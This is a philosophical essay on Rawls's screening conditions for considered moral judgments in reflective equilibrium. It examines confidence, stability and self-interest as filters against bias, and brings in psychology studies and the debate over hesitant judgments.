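# Screening Conditions on Considered Moral Judgments as Protection Against Bias

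## What the conditions are and what they were meant to do

Reflective equilibrium is a method of moral reasoning in which a person adjusts moral judgments and principles until they fit one another. The term also refers to the state the person reaches by doing this. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, named the method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Knight (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, describes it as the most widely used method in contemporary moral and political philosophy. Rawls admitted only "considered judgments" into the process, which are judgments a person makes under conditions thought favourable to judging well. A screening condition is a requirement that a judgment must meet before it may enter the process.

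### How the method works

Knight gives the example of someone who accepts the principle that lying is always wrong but also judges that it would not be wrong to lie to save a life. These are inconsistent, so the person must either weaken the principle or give up the judgment, and the method does not settle in advance which to revise. Other cases, such as lying to spare a friend's feelings or lying to a thief about where the money is, may each require another adjustment.

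Reflective equilibrium has a narrow and a wide form. In the narrow form, a person looks for principles that match their existing judgments, and changes only a few stray judgments to improve the fit. One such principle might be "Never lie, except to save a life." Knight thinks the narrow form provides little justification, since the principles only express what the person already thought. In the wide form, the person must also weigh rival principles, such as the view that a lie is wrong only when it does harm. They must consider the arguments for each principle and any relevant background knowledge, such as how trust between people breaks down. Rawls described the wide form as covering every conception one might plausibly adopt and every relevant argument. He doubted anyone could consider them all, and in practice he compared his own theory with a few familiar rivals.

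Both forms depend heavily on the judgments a person starts with, because a principle gains or loses support according to how well it fits them. Knight writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reflective Equilibrium* that even an elegant and coherent theory must be given up if the person's judgments do not come to agree with it. If a prejudice influences dozens of the starting judgments, a principle that organises them neatly will look well supported, and the person will have turned the prejudice into a theory. The wide form offers some protection by bringing in outside arguments, but the person still assesses those arguments partly with the same judgments.

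This is the reason for checking moral judgments before they enter the process of reflective equilibrium. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a handout from a Harvard philosophy course, makes the check a separate step in its recipe for the narrow form of the method. You start with your initial moral judgments, filter them to get considered ones, and only then propose principles.

### The competent judge of 1951

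Rawls had set out a much longer list of conditions twenty years before *A Theory of Justice*, in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He did not yet speak of reflective equilibrium. He asked whether there is a reasonable procedure for deciding between people's competing interests, and he modeled his approach on inductive logic, the study of how far evidence supports a conclusion. Inductive logicians examine the inferences that people accept in daily life and in science, and try to state the rules behind them. Rawls proposed to do the same with justice. He would identify a class of competent judges, select the judgments of theirs that were most likely to be correct, and then look for principles that would lead someone who deliberately applied them to the same verdict in each case.

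A competent judge has four traits, two of which are intelligence and knowledge. The intelligence is the kind that intelligence tests measure, and Rawls required only a normal level because he assumed that ordinary people have moral insight, not just brilliant ones. The judge also knows what an average intelligent person knows about the world and the consequences of common actions, as well as the particular facts of any case on which he gives an opinion.

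Rawls gave several signs of reasonableness. A reasonable person uses the criteria of inductive logic to decide what to believe, looks for reasons for and against each course of action, and is willing to reconsider an opinion in the light of new evidence. He also knows, or tries to know, his own emotional and moral leanings, and makes allowance for them. He neither overlooks the influence of prejudice nor gives in to it on the grounds that it will decide the matter anyway.

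The remaining trait is sympathetic knowledge of the interests that conflict in a case. Some of this knowledge comes from direct experience, but no one can have lived through every interest, so the judge must also be able to imagine what an interest means to the people who have it, without judging its worth by his own preferences. Rawls wanted the judge to lay out all the conflicting interests and appraise each as carefully as if it were his own. This condition bears on prejudice more directly than any other in the scheme, because a person who appraises a despised group's interests that carefully has already largely given up the prejudice.

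Rawls chose these traits because, he said, experience shows them to be necessary if we are to expect a person to come to know something. He contrasted his choice with ideologies, which he said claim the knowledge of justice for one race, class or institution, and so define competence by characteristics that have no known connection with knowing anything. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, accordingly read the scheme as open to any adult of intellectual integrity with some basic education, whatever their background, which seems fair. Still, somebody has to decide who falls short of "normal" intelligence or of what the average person knows, and Rawls admitted that his tests were vague.

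### The seven tests of a judgment

Even a competent judge may decide a case while frightened, or with money riding on the answer. Rawls therefore set seven further tests for the judgments themselves:

1. The judge must be immune from the reasonably foreseeable consequences of the judgment. For example, nobody will punish him for deciding one way and not the other. Rawls's reason was that fear is a recognised obstruction to determining what is just.
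2. The judge must not stand to gain from the decision in any immediate and personal way, because partiality is a recognised obstruction too.
3. The case must involve an actual conflict of interests, which rules out hypothetical cases. Preferably it is also not especially difficult, and of a kind likely to arise in ordinary life. Rawls wanted judgments on problems that people know and have had a chance to think about.
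4. A careful inquiry into the facts must come first, together with a fair opportunity for everyone concerned to state their side. Without knowledge of the relevant facts, a judge reaches a just decision only by chance.
5. The judge must feel certain of the judgment. Rawls called this "certitude" and separated it sharply from certainty, which is a logical relation between a proposition and its evidence. He thought it more profitable to study judgments that seem correct to the people who make them than judgments that seem wrong or confused even to them.
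6. The judgment must be stable, by which Rawls meant that competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases in the same way. If a third of them decide one way, a third the opposite way, and the rest do not know, none of their judgments counts. It seemed to him unreasonable to have confidence in a judgment on which competent people disagree.
7. The judgment must be intuitive with respect to ethical principles. It may follow a long inquiry, and may even apply a common-sense rule such as the rule that one ought to keep promises, but the judge must not have reached it by a conscious and systematic use of ethical principles. Otherwise one would be testing a principle against verdicts that the principle had itself produced.

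Fear, partiality, ignorance of the facts and disagreement among competent people are all plausible signs of error, but Rawls's reason for requiring certitude has little to do with error. He argued at that point only that confident judgments make better material for study, not that they are more often right. Yet this requirement was kept longer than several that were better justified. His reason for requiring a fair hearing is also odd, because he defended the hearing only as a way to get the facts. By that reasoning, a judge who already had the facts from another source could do without it. Rawls might have added that the people concerned have a claim to speak, or that they know things about their own interests that a judge is likely to get wrong.

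Rawls wrote that considered judgments may contain "deviations, or confusions" even after passing the tests, and that a good principle will sometimes lead competent people to give a judgment up. His example is that people often condemn someone's character, then withdraw the condemnation when reminded of the rule that no one deserves moral condemnation for traits he would have had even if he had chosen otherwise. Ideally one would then find out what had caused the error in the old judgment, such as a false belief about the facts or a narrow bias.

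He also thought that individual leanings would tend to cancel out once the principles had to fit the judgments of many people on a wide variety of cases. That works for random errors, which differ from person to person or from day to day, but not for a shared bias, which leads most members of a group to err in the same direction. Adding more judges from the same group will only make the mistaken verdict look more secure. The test of agreement has the same weakness unless the "other places" lie outside the group.

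### The shorter lists of 1971 and 2001

In *A Theory of Justice* Rawls shortened the scheme to a paragraph. He defined considered judgments as those "in which our moral capacities are most likely to be displayed without distortion". He set aside judgments a person makes with hesitation or little confidence, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain one way or the other. The remaining judgments come from someone who has the ability, the opportunity and the desire to reach a correct decision, in circumstances where the common excuses for a mistake do not apply.

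In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Knight gives an example of each of the three terms: being reasonably well informed for ability, not being scared or upset for opportunity, and having nothing to gain or lose from the result for desire. The last example doesn't match desire closely, because someone with a great deal to lose may badly want to get the answer right, and someone with no stake may not care.

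Rawls kept the three conditions in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), a late summary of his theory. He allowed that it may be enough if we have no apparent interest in failing to judge soundly, and he compared considered judgments with the verdicts of judges, umpires and referees, whose positions are meant to encourage impartiality. He did not repeat the exclusion of hesitant judgments, but he said that we treat some judgments as fixed points we never expect to withdraw, and quoted Abraham Lincoln, "If slavery is not wrong, nothing is wrong."

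| Condition | Bears on | 1951 | 1971 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal intelligence and general knowledge | person | yes | as "ability" | as "ability" |
| Reasonableness | person | yes | in part, as "desire" to judge correctly | in part, as "desire" to judge soundly |
| Sympathetic knowledge of others' interests | person | yes | dropped | dropped |
| No fear of consequences, no personal gain | circumstances | yes | yes | yes, in general terms |
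| Calm | circumstances | no separate test | yes | as "opportunity" |
| Inquiry into the facts | circumstances | yes | only as "ability" | only as "ability" |
| Fair hearing for all concerned | circumstances | yes | dropped | dropped |
| Actual and familiar case | judgment | yes | dropped | dropped |
| Confidence | judgment | yes, as "certitude" | yes | not repeated |
| Agreement of competent judges | judgment | yes | dropped | dropped |
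| No conscious use of ethical principles | judgment | yes | dropped | dropped |

Rawls had no separate test for calm in 1951, although he did remark that we would have little confidence in principles drawn from the judgments of people under strong emotional duress. The meaning of "stable" has also changed. When Rechnitzer and Schmidt list the later conditions, they mention keeping a judgment constant over a certain period as an alternative to holding it with confidence. The 1971 passage contains no such requirement, and the stability test of 1951 concerned agreement across the whole class of competent judges. These requirements are very different, since one person can hold the same view for forty years without other competent judges sharing it.

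The lost conditions (sympathetic knowledge, the fair hearing and the agreement of competent judges) all made a judgment depend in some way on other people. One person alone can satisfy everything on the shorter lists. This suited the 1971 book, where Rawls set out to describe a single person's sense of justice and said that, for the time being, only the views of the reader and the author counted. Other people still have a place in his theory. In the wide form of the method they supply rival arguments, and in 2001 agreement returns as a goal, since all citizens in Rawls's ideal society end up affirming the same conception of justice. But a person can fail to look for an argument, or look for it and dismiss it. A hearing that must take place before the judgment counts is harder to skip. Rawls noted in 1971 that he was following the general point of view of the earlier article, and did not discuss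 what he had left out.

Rawls also dropped the requirements that judgments be intuitive and concern actual cases, which made it easier for whole classes of judgment to qualify. He could then count convictions "at all levels of generality", as he put it in 1974, so a belief in the equal worth of persons could count alongside a verdict on one dispute. Philosophers have since made heavy use of invented cases as well, such as those about runaway trolleys.

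### Why no condition concerns content

Conditions can apply to the person, the circumstances or the judgment, and this affects how much they exclude. Failing a requirement of normal intelligence disqualifies all of a person's moral judgments. A requirement of freedom from fear concerns the circumstances, so a frightened person can judge again once the danger has passed. A requirement of confidence excludes only the particular judgment the person is unsure of.

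However, none of the lists excludes a judgment because of what it asserts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes considered judgments as "not limited as to their content". A person may have the ability, opportunity and desire to decide rightly, feel confident, and still be grossly mistaken. The conditions do not exclude a calm and confident defence of slavery merely because it defends slavery. The agreement test of 1951 comes closest to an exception, because a verdict passes only if other competent judges have also reached it, but the test does not favour any particular verdict.

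Rawls deliberately kept the content of judgments out of the conditions to avoid circularity. He wanted to count the fact that competent judges seem to apply a principle intuitively as one reason to accept it. That fact would be no reason at all if "competent" meant "applies this principle". For example, if a philosopher admitted only judgments that condemn slavery, the fit between those judgments and a principle of equal liberty would be no evidence for the principle, because it was guaranteed from the start. The requirement that judgments be intuitive guards against the same circularity in individual judgments.

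Because the conditions avoid circularity, they can screen out a bad judgment only by how the person came to it or holds it. The shorter lists of conditions therefore can't screen out a prejudice that doesn't show in someone's mood, confidence or personal stake.

### Weak and strong filters, and how a filter fails

Several writers call the conditions a filter. Rechnitzer and Schmidt distinguish a strong filter, which admits only judgments for which one can already give positive reasons, from a weak filter, which removes only judgments that show an obvious source of error. They class Rawls's later conditions as a weak filter, because passing them gives a judgment no justification. All of its justification comes afterwards, from its place in the equilibrium. They add that Rawls does not claim that the conditions lead towards truth. That is right about his later lists of conditions, but less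 so about the 1951 list. Rawls said then that he was selecting the judgments "most likely to be correct", and if many competent judges in different places had independently reached the same verdict, their agreement would have been a positive reason to trust it. His first scheme therefore had some features of a strong filter, which he later dropped.

Lenman (2015), in *Moral Inquiry and Mob Psychology*, instead argues that the main virtue of a considered judgment is that it remains stable under reflection, unlike the gut reactions that some psychologists call intuitions. Judgments made in fright do not count unless the person stands by them after calming down. The filter is then a first, rough use of the test that the whole method applies. A judgment that began in anger can be admitted later if it outlasts the anger, but so can a prejudice that someone picked up in fear and has held calmly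 ever since. Lenman relies on later scrutiny of a judgment's causes to deal with some such cases. For example, if he learned that he disapproved of a friend's cycling to work only because a hypnotist had made him feel disgust at the word "often", he would withdraw the disapproval.

A screening condition can admit a prejudiced or baseless judgment (a false admission) or exclude a sound one (a false exclusion). Critics of reflective equilibrium mostly complain that Rawls's conditions admit too much, while some of its defenders complain that they exclude too much. In a case from Rechnitzer and Schmidt, a person who thinks "I am being treated unfairly here" has a stake in the matter and is quite possibly upset, but may be entirely right. Tightening a condition often reduces false admissions but increases false exclusions. Requiring more confidence, for instance, removes more baseless hunches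 but also more sound judgments that people hold tentatively.

If the filter wrongly admits a judgment, that judgment can still be rejected later, when it conflicts with principles and other judgments. This later correction is not available for a judgment the filter wrongly excludes, which is one reason Rechnitzer and Schmidt would abandon the filter. But the correction works only if something else in the set conflicts with the bad judgment, and a shared bias is likely to have shaped many of a person's judgments, including those that might have exposed it.

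## Confidence and stability

A person may feel certain of a moral judgment, may give the same verdict when asked again a month later, and may find that other people agree. Any one of these can occur without the others. A juror can feel certain at night and change sides by morning, and a whole town can lean the same way on a question that nobody there feels sure about. Rawls's 1951 test of certitude covers only the feeling of certainty, while his test of stability combines repetition with agreement.

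### Why each might be a sign of reliability

Ordinary experience supports treating confidence as a sign of accuracy. Koriat (2008) notes in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* that people are typically right more often on the general-knowledge questions they feel surer about. One likely reason is that people feel doubt when the considerations they can think of conflict, and when those considerations all agree, the question is usually easy.

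The argument for repetition rests more on logic. Suppose someone judges this week that a surgeon should not kill one patient to save five others, and next week that she should. At least one of those judgments is wrong. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) argue that without independent grounds for deciding which, the person cannot tell whether to trust either. They compare this to a disagreement between two equally competent people, except that here the opponent is the same person, who cannot be dismissed as less competent.

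If moral judgments can be correct or incorrect in some sense, the rate at which people reverse them gives a minimum error rate. If people reverse 14% of their judgments between two occasions, at least one judgment in each reversed pair is wrong, so at least 7% of all the judgments are wrong. The reversal rate doesn't give a maximum, because someone who never changes his mind can be wrong every time.

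Agreement is strong evidence when judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose two judges each decide 80% of yes-or-no cases correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so they will agree in 68%. When they agree, they will be right about 94% of the time. Now suppose the two judges learned their opinions from the same teacher and make the same mistakes. They will agree in every case but still be right in only 80%.

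Disagreement can also help people assess a judgment without disqualifying it. The political philosopher David Miller, quoted in Knight's *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, doubts that people can tell whether a judgment is considered just by examining how confident they feel. He thinks they should find out whether those around them share it and, if not, try to find out why. This is a less strict use of other people's views than Rawls made in 1951.

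### Random error, shared bias and the arithmetic of filters

A judge makes a random error when he overlooks a fact because he slept badly, or when he dislikes lawyers for personal reasons. If most people in a group believe that women cannot manage money, that belief is a shared bias.

If the judge hears the case again after a good night's sleep, he will probably notice the fact he overlooked, but he will still dislike lawyers. Exposing that dislike takes a second judge. If both judges grew up believing that women cannot manage money, they will not catch the mistake by rehearing the case together, and it will stand until someone who does not share the belief objects.

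A filter increases the share of correct judgments only if correct judgments pass it more often than incorrect ones do. The exact relation is:

odds after filtering = odds before filtering × (pass rate of correct judgments ÷ pass rate of incorrect judgments)

The odds are the number of correct judgments for each incorrect one. If both kinds pass the filter at the same rate, the set gets smaller but the odds stay the same.

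Suppose that 80 of 100 judgments are correct, and that people feel certain of 85% of the correct ones but only 40% of the incorrect ones. Screening out the uncertain judgments leaves 68 correct and 8 incorrect ones. The odds that a judgment is correct rise from 4:1 to 8.5:1, and the correct share rises from 80% to about 89%. However, the screening also excludes 12 correct judgments.

Suppose 90 of 100 people share a prejudice about a question and the other 10 judge it correctly. If 85% of the prejudiced people feel certain but only 40% of the others do, a filter that keeps only judgments held with certainty will admit, on average, 76.5 prejudiced judgments and 4 correct ones. The share of correct judgments then falls from 10% to about 5%.

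| | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly sound judgments, before filtering | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Mostly sound judgments, after filtering | 68 | 8 | 89% |
| Shared prejudice, before filtering | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Shared prejudice, after filtering | 4 | 76.5 | 5% |

These figures are only illustrations, but they show why people in the prejudiced group would notice nothing wrong. They apply the same condition as everyone else, and they feel certain. The same calculation works for one person with a hundred judgments, 90 of which come from a prejudice she grew up with and 10 from stray moments of doubt. The calculation assumes, though, that people feel surer of a view when most people around them hold it.

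### Confidence follows the majority

Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, found evidence in the 1970s for the assumption that people are more often right when they feel surer. He asked people to match pairs of opposites from languages they did not know with their English equivalents, for example *chou* and *mei* with "beautiful" and "ugly". They got 58% right, where guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy rose with their confidence, from 54% for wild guesses to 66% for the matches they felt surest of. Koriat then ran the task again with many pairs for which most people choose the wrong translation. On those pairs, people felt surer when they were wrong than when they were right.

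Koriat's 2008 experiment tested the same idea with general knowledge. He gave 41 psychology students 105 two-choice questions and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer from 50% (a guess) to 100%. He deliberately included misleading questions. A clear majority of the students chose the correct answer on 35 questions and the wrong one on 13. The remaining 57 produced no clear majority.

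Koriat then calculated how well each student's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The correlation was 0.47 on the questions that the majority got right, −0.24 on those that the majority got wrong, and close to zero on the rest. Students answered only 23% of the misleading questions correctly, yet on average gave themselves a 69% chance of being right. The pattern was much the same in the better-informed half of the group.

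After a short break, the students answered all the questions again. They repeated 86% of the answers that most students had given and 77% of the less popular ones, and on the misleading questions they repeated wrong answers more often than right ones. Repetition has the same weakness as confidence, but to a much smaller degree. If these two rates applied to the examples above, keeping only repeated judgments would raise the correct share from 80% to about 82% in the first case and lower it from 10% to about 9% in the second.

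Koriat concludes that confidence goes with the popularity of an answer rather than its correctness, but his data show that it is somewhat related to correctness too. When he compared the misleading questions with straightforward ones that had equally large majorities, students were about 16 points more confident in the majority answer than in the minority answer if the majority was right, but only about 5 points more confident if it was wrong. If moral judgments behave the same way, the second illustration is too pessimistic, because it gives a mistaken majority the same advantage in confidence as a correct one. Koriat also chose the misleading questions himself, so their number doesn't show how often majorities are wrong in everyday life.

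Unlike general-knowledge questions, prejudices seldom have an answer that a researcher can look up. Koriat and Adiv (2012), in *Confidence in one's social beliefs*, later tested beliefs closer to prejudices. They showed 41 students 60 statements such as "Old people are a heavy burden on society". The students marked each one true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, going through the list six times over two days. In the first round, students who gave the more common answer to a statement had an average confidence of 79, compared with 69 for those who gave the less common one. Those in the minority tended to be less confident when the majority was larger.

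Confidence also predicted whether students would repeat an answer. They repeated 97% of the answers they had felt relatively sure of and 86% of the others. This somewhat supports treating constancy over time as a substitute for confidence, as Rechnitzer and Schmidt do when they list Rawls's later conditions. It also means that requiring both will remove fewer additional judgments than one might expect.

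Students' confidence varied more with how steadily they held a view (about 17 points) than with how many others shared it (about 6 points). Students who consistently held an unpopular view could therefore still feel quite sure of it. A confidence filter was most likely to exclude the judgments of students who held an unpopular view and wavered about it, as people who are just beginning to question a common belief are likely to do.

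Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, explains such results by how people choose answers. A person facing a question calls to mind a few considerations, including memories, associations and hunches, and picks the answer that most of them support. The more consistently these considerations support the answer, the more confident the person feels. This confidence is in effect an estimate of the chance that a new set of considerations would lead to the same answer.

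People with similar experience draw from largely the same stock of considerations. Koriat and Adiv give an example in which 70% of the stock favours one answer and each person draws seven considerations. The chance that six or seven of them favour the common answer is 33%, compared with 0.4% for the other answer. On the same assumptions, about 87% of people will end up with the common answer, and nearly four in ten of them will have drawn at least six considerations in its favour, compared with only about 3% of those who end up with the other answer.

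Nobody in this model gives way to social pressure, and Koriat et al. (2018) argue that the process of choosing can by itself make majorities more confident. If they are right, someone from a prejudiced society who is alone, calm and has nothing to gain can still feel surer of the prejudice than of her doubts, because her society has supplied most of the considerations that come to her mind. They also cite studies in which questioning made witnesses more confident but no more accurate, and others in which extra information had the same effect on people's judgments. Repeatedly reviewing a moral judgment might therefore produce certitude without improving the judgment.

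None of these experiments tested moral judgments about cases, and the two with 41 participants drew on psychology students at one university. But the pattern recurs across very different tasks. Koriat (2011) found it even in simple perceptual comparisons, such as judging which of two lines is longer.

### How stable moral judgments are

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested whether people repeat their moral judgments when asked again. They gave 288 people, nearly all from the United Kingdom, six dilemmas in which someone could cause one death to prevent five. In one, a surgeon could kill a patient for his organs. In another, someone could divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers into a room with one. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". They rated the same acts again six to eight days later, with the characters'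 names changed to make the stories harder to recognise.

The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would mean that people's ratings matched perfectly relative to one another. About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the other way. Reversals ranged from 8% of ratings in the surgeon case to 20% in the gas case. The average reversal covered more than three and a half points, so reversals were seldom small shifts around the middle of the scale. Just over half of the participants reversed at least one of their six verdicts within the week.

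A change of verdict is no cause for concern if the person has found a good reason for it. To check whether people had such reasons, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked the same people to return for a third session, and 241 provided usable answers. If they had, the changes should mostly have lasted. Instead, the odds of a reversal between the second and third sessions were about five times as high for people who had already reversed their verdict once as for those who had not. People who reported changing their minds after further thought or discussion accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals. This figure deserves less weight because, as the researchers acknowledge, people often do not know why they changed their minds.

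The researchers did not ask participants how confident they felt, so their study cannot show whether a certitude test would have removed the unstable verdicts. They also did not test professional philosophers, but they cite studies in which irrelevant factors, such as the order of the cases, swayed philosophers too.

The strangeness of such cases does not seem to make judgments about them unusually unstable. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that judgments about dilemmas were roughly as stable as judgments about the general moral statements in two standard questionnaires. This matters for reflective equilibrium because Rawls later allowed considered judgments at every level of generality. If general convictions were much steadier than verdicts on cases, they could anchor the rest, but Rehren's results give little reason to expect this.

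More recently, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) used a more realistic choice in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, they recruited 82 people for up to ten sessions over two weeks and repeated six of the choices in every session. Almost everyone agreed on three of the six, and the average participant picked the same patient in those more than 99% of the time. On the other three, opinion split between roughly 53 to 47 and 72 to 28, and participants picked the patient they usually chose only 86% to 88% of the time.

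After each choice, participants had to confirm it or go back. They went back in fewer than 2% of trials, even on the contested cases. People therefore regularly confirmed choices that they made differently on another day, so asking whether they were sure would not have detected the instability.

People in this study were most stable where they agreed most, surely in part because the uncontroversial choices were easy. A patient who would gain 20 years of life is a more obvious choice than one who would gain 5, if most of the other facts also favour the first patient. In such cases, people may agree and remain stable because their judgment is right. But judgments based on a prejudice that nearly everyone in a society shares will also seem easy to its members, who will probably repeat them just as reliably. A stability condition would then mostly remove judgments on questions that people in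 that society still dispute.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney study on a larger scale. The 404 people whose answers they analysed had each completed three to five sessions, and on average changed their response to a repeated choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session to see which facts about the patients the person was relying on. Some participants seemed to simplify their method over time by considering fewer facts, while others varied from session to session with no clear direction.

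Keswani and colleagues ask which of these answers an AI system should learn from, since developers usually collect people's moral preferences only once. They distinguish legitimate change, such as a view that develops through reflection, from noise caused by tiredness or lapses of attention. A stability condition treats both the same way. If someone gives up a prejudice between sessions, the condition excludes her verdicts because they changed, but it accepts those of a neighbour who never reconsidered. The condition would work better if it excluded only unexplained reversals and kept the later verdict when the person could give a reason for the change. However, she would have to judge for herself whether the reason was good, and a prejudice could influence that judgment too.

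Agreement among people raises a similar difficulty. A developer who trains a model only on the answers that most annotators gave is using a version of Rawls's old agreement test. This test will remove one person's careless answers much more reliably than a bias that most annotators share.

### Should hesitant judgments count?

Several philosophers would include judgments that people hold with little confidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joseph Raz argued in 1982 that excluding them defeats Rawls's own purpose. If the aim is to describe our moral capacity, leaving out some of our moral judgments makes the description incomplete. A hesitant judgment will probably be given up when it conflicts with firmer ones, but that is no reason to exclude it from the start.

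Knight supports the same conclusion with an example about two principles, P and Q, which give different verdicts on ten cases. A person accepts all ten of P's verdicts, but with little confidence. She accepts one of Q's verdicts with complete confidence and has no confidence in the other nine. If only confident judgments count, Q matches one judgment and P matches none, so she must prefer Q. Knight finds it bizarre to give the ten weaker judgments no weight.

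He gives no numbers, but adding some makes the filter's effect easier to see. Let a judgment held with complete confidence count as 1 and each weak judgment as some smaller amount *w*. P then scores 10*w* and Q scores 1, so P wins whenever *w* is greater than 0.1. If *w* is 0.2, P leads by 2 to 1. If *w* is 0.05, Q leads by 1 to 0.5, and Knight accepts that one very firm judgment may outweigh many weak ones. With the filter, Q wins by 1 to 0 in both cases. The filter therefore changes the result only when the weak judgments together outweigh the firm one but each is too weak to pass the filter.

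The addition assumes that the ten judgments are separate pieces of evidence. If they all come from a single hunch, or from one thing the person heard as a child, counting them separately exaggerates their support, and P's real score may be closer to *w* than to 10*w*. Knight's argument still holds, because even *w* is more than nothing, but a person who counts weak judgments as evidence also has to ask where they came from.

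The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the example of a person with far-right commitments who still sees some appeal in equality and liberty. He has little confidence in these values and no clear idea of what they involve. A confidence condition removes his judgments in favor of equality and liberty and keeps the commitments he feels sure of. If he had kept the weaker judgments, he might have found principles that supported them.

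Rechnitzer and Schmidt quote a historical example from the philosopher de Maagt. When most people regarded homosexuality as a sin, someone who judged otherwise may well have been hesitant about it, and de Maagt does not want a moral method to exclude progressive judgments for that reason. Koriat and Adiv's results make this hesitation plausible, since their students were less sure when they gave the less common answer. The same problem arises in the second illustration. If the dissenters are right but feel certain only 40% of the time, the filter excludes six in ten of them.

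The example is persuasive partly because most readers now think that the hesitant person was right. Other people in the same period will have had doubts that pointed towards views worse than the common one, and dropping the condition would admit those doubts too. Admitting the hesitant person's judgment would also not be enough to save it. Rawls wrote in 1974 that people must make their revisions with conviction and confidence as well, so someone who merely suspects that the common view is wrong has no licence to revise it.

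The hesitant judgment needs support from other commitments. The same person may also suspect that conduct which harms nobody is not a sin, and that his neighbours are repeating what they heard in church. Rechnitzer and Schmidt point out that several weak commitments can together outweigh a strong one, but this can happen only if the person has not screened any of them out.

Most of these critics would still give confidence some weight. Knight expects people to consider how deeply they hold each belief, which preserves some of the majority's advantage in the later stages. The effect may be fairly small. Suppose 90 people hold a prejudice with the average confidence that Koriat and Adiv found for common answers, and 10 dissenters have the average confidence for uncommon ones. Weighting every judgment by its confidence reduces the dissenters' share from 10% to about 9%, whereas the all-or-nothing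 filter in the illustration reduced it to 5%. The comparison is rough, because nobody knows how a rating of 69 out of 100 should translate into weight, but it favours weighting over exclusion.

The moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon defends a more modest version of the confidence condition. He sees nothing wrong with trying to account for every judgment, including the hesitant ones, but since nobody can examine them all at once, he thinks the confident ones may be a good place to start. Knight doubts that they are even a sensible place to start. Rechnitzer and Schmidt allow that a filter could save time when an inquiry has to finish soon, but they think moral philosophy is seldom under such pressure. They also worry that people who start only from views they feel sure of will be more reluctant to revise them.

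Scanlon's advice does little harm if the person later returns to the judgments she set aside. In Knight's example, she would begin with Q, add the ten weaker judgments later, and switch to P if together they were strong enough. But by then she may have used Q to settle other questions, and each of those decisions will make the weaker judgments look more like mistakes. She would do better to write down the hesitant judgments at the start and weigh them before she settles on a principle.

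## Freedom from self-interest and impartiality

All three of Rawls's lists exclude judgments by people who stand to gain from the answer. Self-interest can bias a judgment, as most people know from meeting someone who thought the larger share was fairly theirs. This condition is weaker than the kind of impartiality that requires a person to give everyone's interests equal weight, though the two are easy to confuse.

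### Having no stake and giving equal weight

Suppose a magistrate from a distant town has to decide whether a migrant family may draw water from a village well. He will never drink from the well, owns no land nearby, and earns the same salary whatever he decides, so he has nothing to gain. But he thinks migrants matter less than villagers, so he sends the family away. He meets Rawls's condition without being impartial in the stronger sense.

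A person can also have a large stake in a case and still judge it impartially. Suppose a mother has one dose of a medicine that both her son and a neighbour's daughter need. She badly wants her son to have it, but she decides that the girl should, because the girl is sicker. The mother gives the two children equal weight despite her stake. Rawls's condition would exclude her judgment and admit the magistrate's.

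Rechnitzer and Schmidt therefore describe the condition as impartiality "in a very weak sense". Rawls came closer to the stronger sense in 1951, when he required a competent judge to appraise each interest as carefully as his own. By 1971 he had moved that idea out of the conditions and into his theory of justice. There he imagines people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, or what race they will be.

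A good reason to keep the veil out of the conditions is that if only judgments made from behind it could enter reflective equilibrium, those judgments would favour Rawls's own principles from the outset. Rechnitzer and Schmidt point out that the weak condition avoids this, because rival theories can meet it too. Utilitarians, who judge acts or institutions by the total well-being they produce, also claim to be impartial. Rawls treated a utilitarian device, the impartial sympathetic spectator, as a serious alternative to the veil.

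They also give an argument for the weak condition that does not depend on error rates. One could hold that a judgment someone makes purely for his own benefit is not a moral judgment, so moral philosophy loses nothing by excluding it. This argument applies to a man who calls a tax unjust only because he has to pay it. It does not apply to the magistrate, who sincerely believes he is doing right, or to a defender of slavery who owned no slaves and did not expect to profit from any.

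### The objection that the condition silences victims

In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), the philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued that even the weak condition excludes too much. Their example is the judgment that a person should not receive less consideration because she is a person of colour. When a person of colour makes this judgment, it is closely tied to her own interests, so Rawls's condition seems to exclude it. Kelly and McGrath think it should not be excluded, because she has excellent justification for it whatever she stands to gain from its truth, and she would be mistaken to set it aside.

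The force of the example depends on what counts as standing to gain. In 1951 Rawls was thinking of a judge who might profit from a decision because it would take effect. A woman working out her moral principles at home gains nothing by concluding that colour is irrelevant, since her employer will treat her as before. She gains only if other people accept the conclusion and act on it. If the condition covers only direct gains from giving a verdict, her judgment passes. But private reflection rarely brings such gains, so on this reading the condition would exclude very little and would also miss wishful thinking.

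If the condition covers any interest in the truth of a judgment, it excludes many more people than Kelly and McGrath mention. Rawls set aside judgments made when we stand to gain "one way or the other". White people in a society that favours them stand to lose that advantage, so their judgments about it would also be excluded, along with most people's judgments about taxes, wages and inheritance. In practice, people would probably apply the condition unevenly, because it is easier to notice the self-interest of someone who asks for equal treatment than that of someone who already enjoys better treatment.

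Rawls's stated reason for the condition suggests a milder reading. He worried about "excessive attention to our own interests", which implies that some attention is appropriate. A person who counts her own interests for as much as anyone else's is not giving them excessive attention. This reading helps with the example, but it makes the condition much harder to apply, because someone has to decide how much attention is too much.

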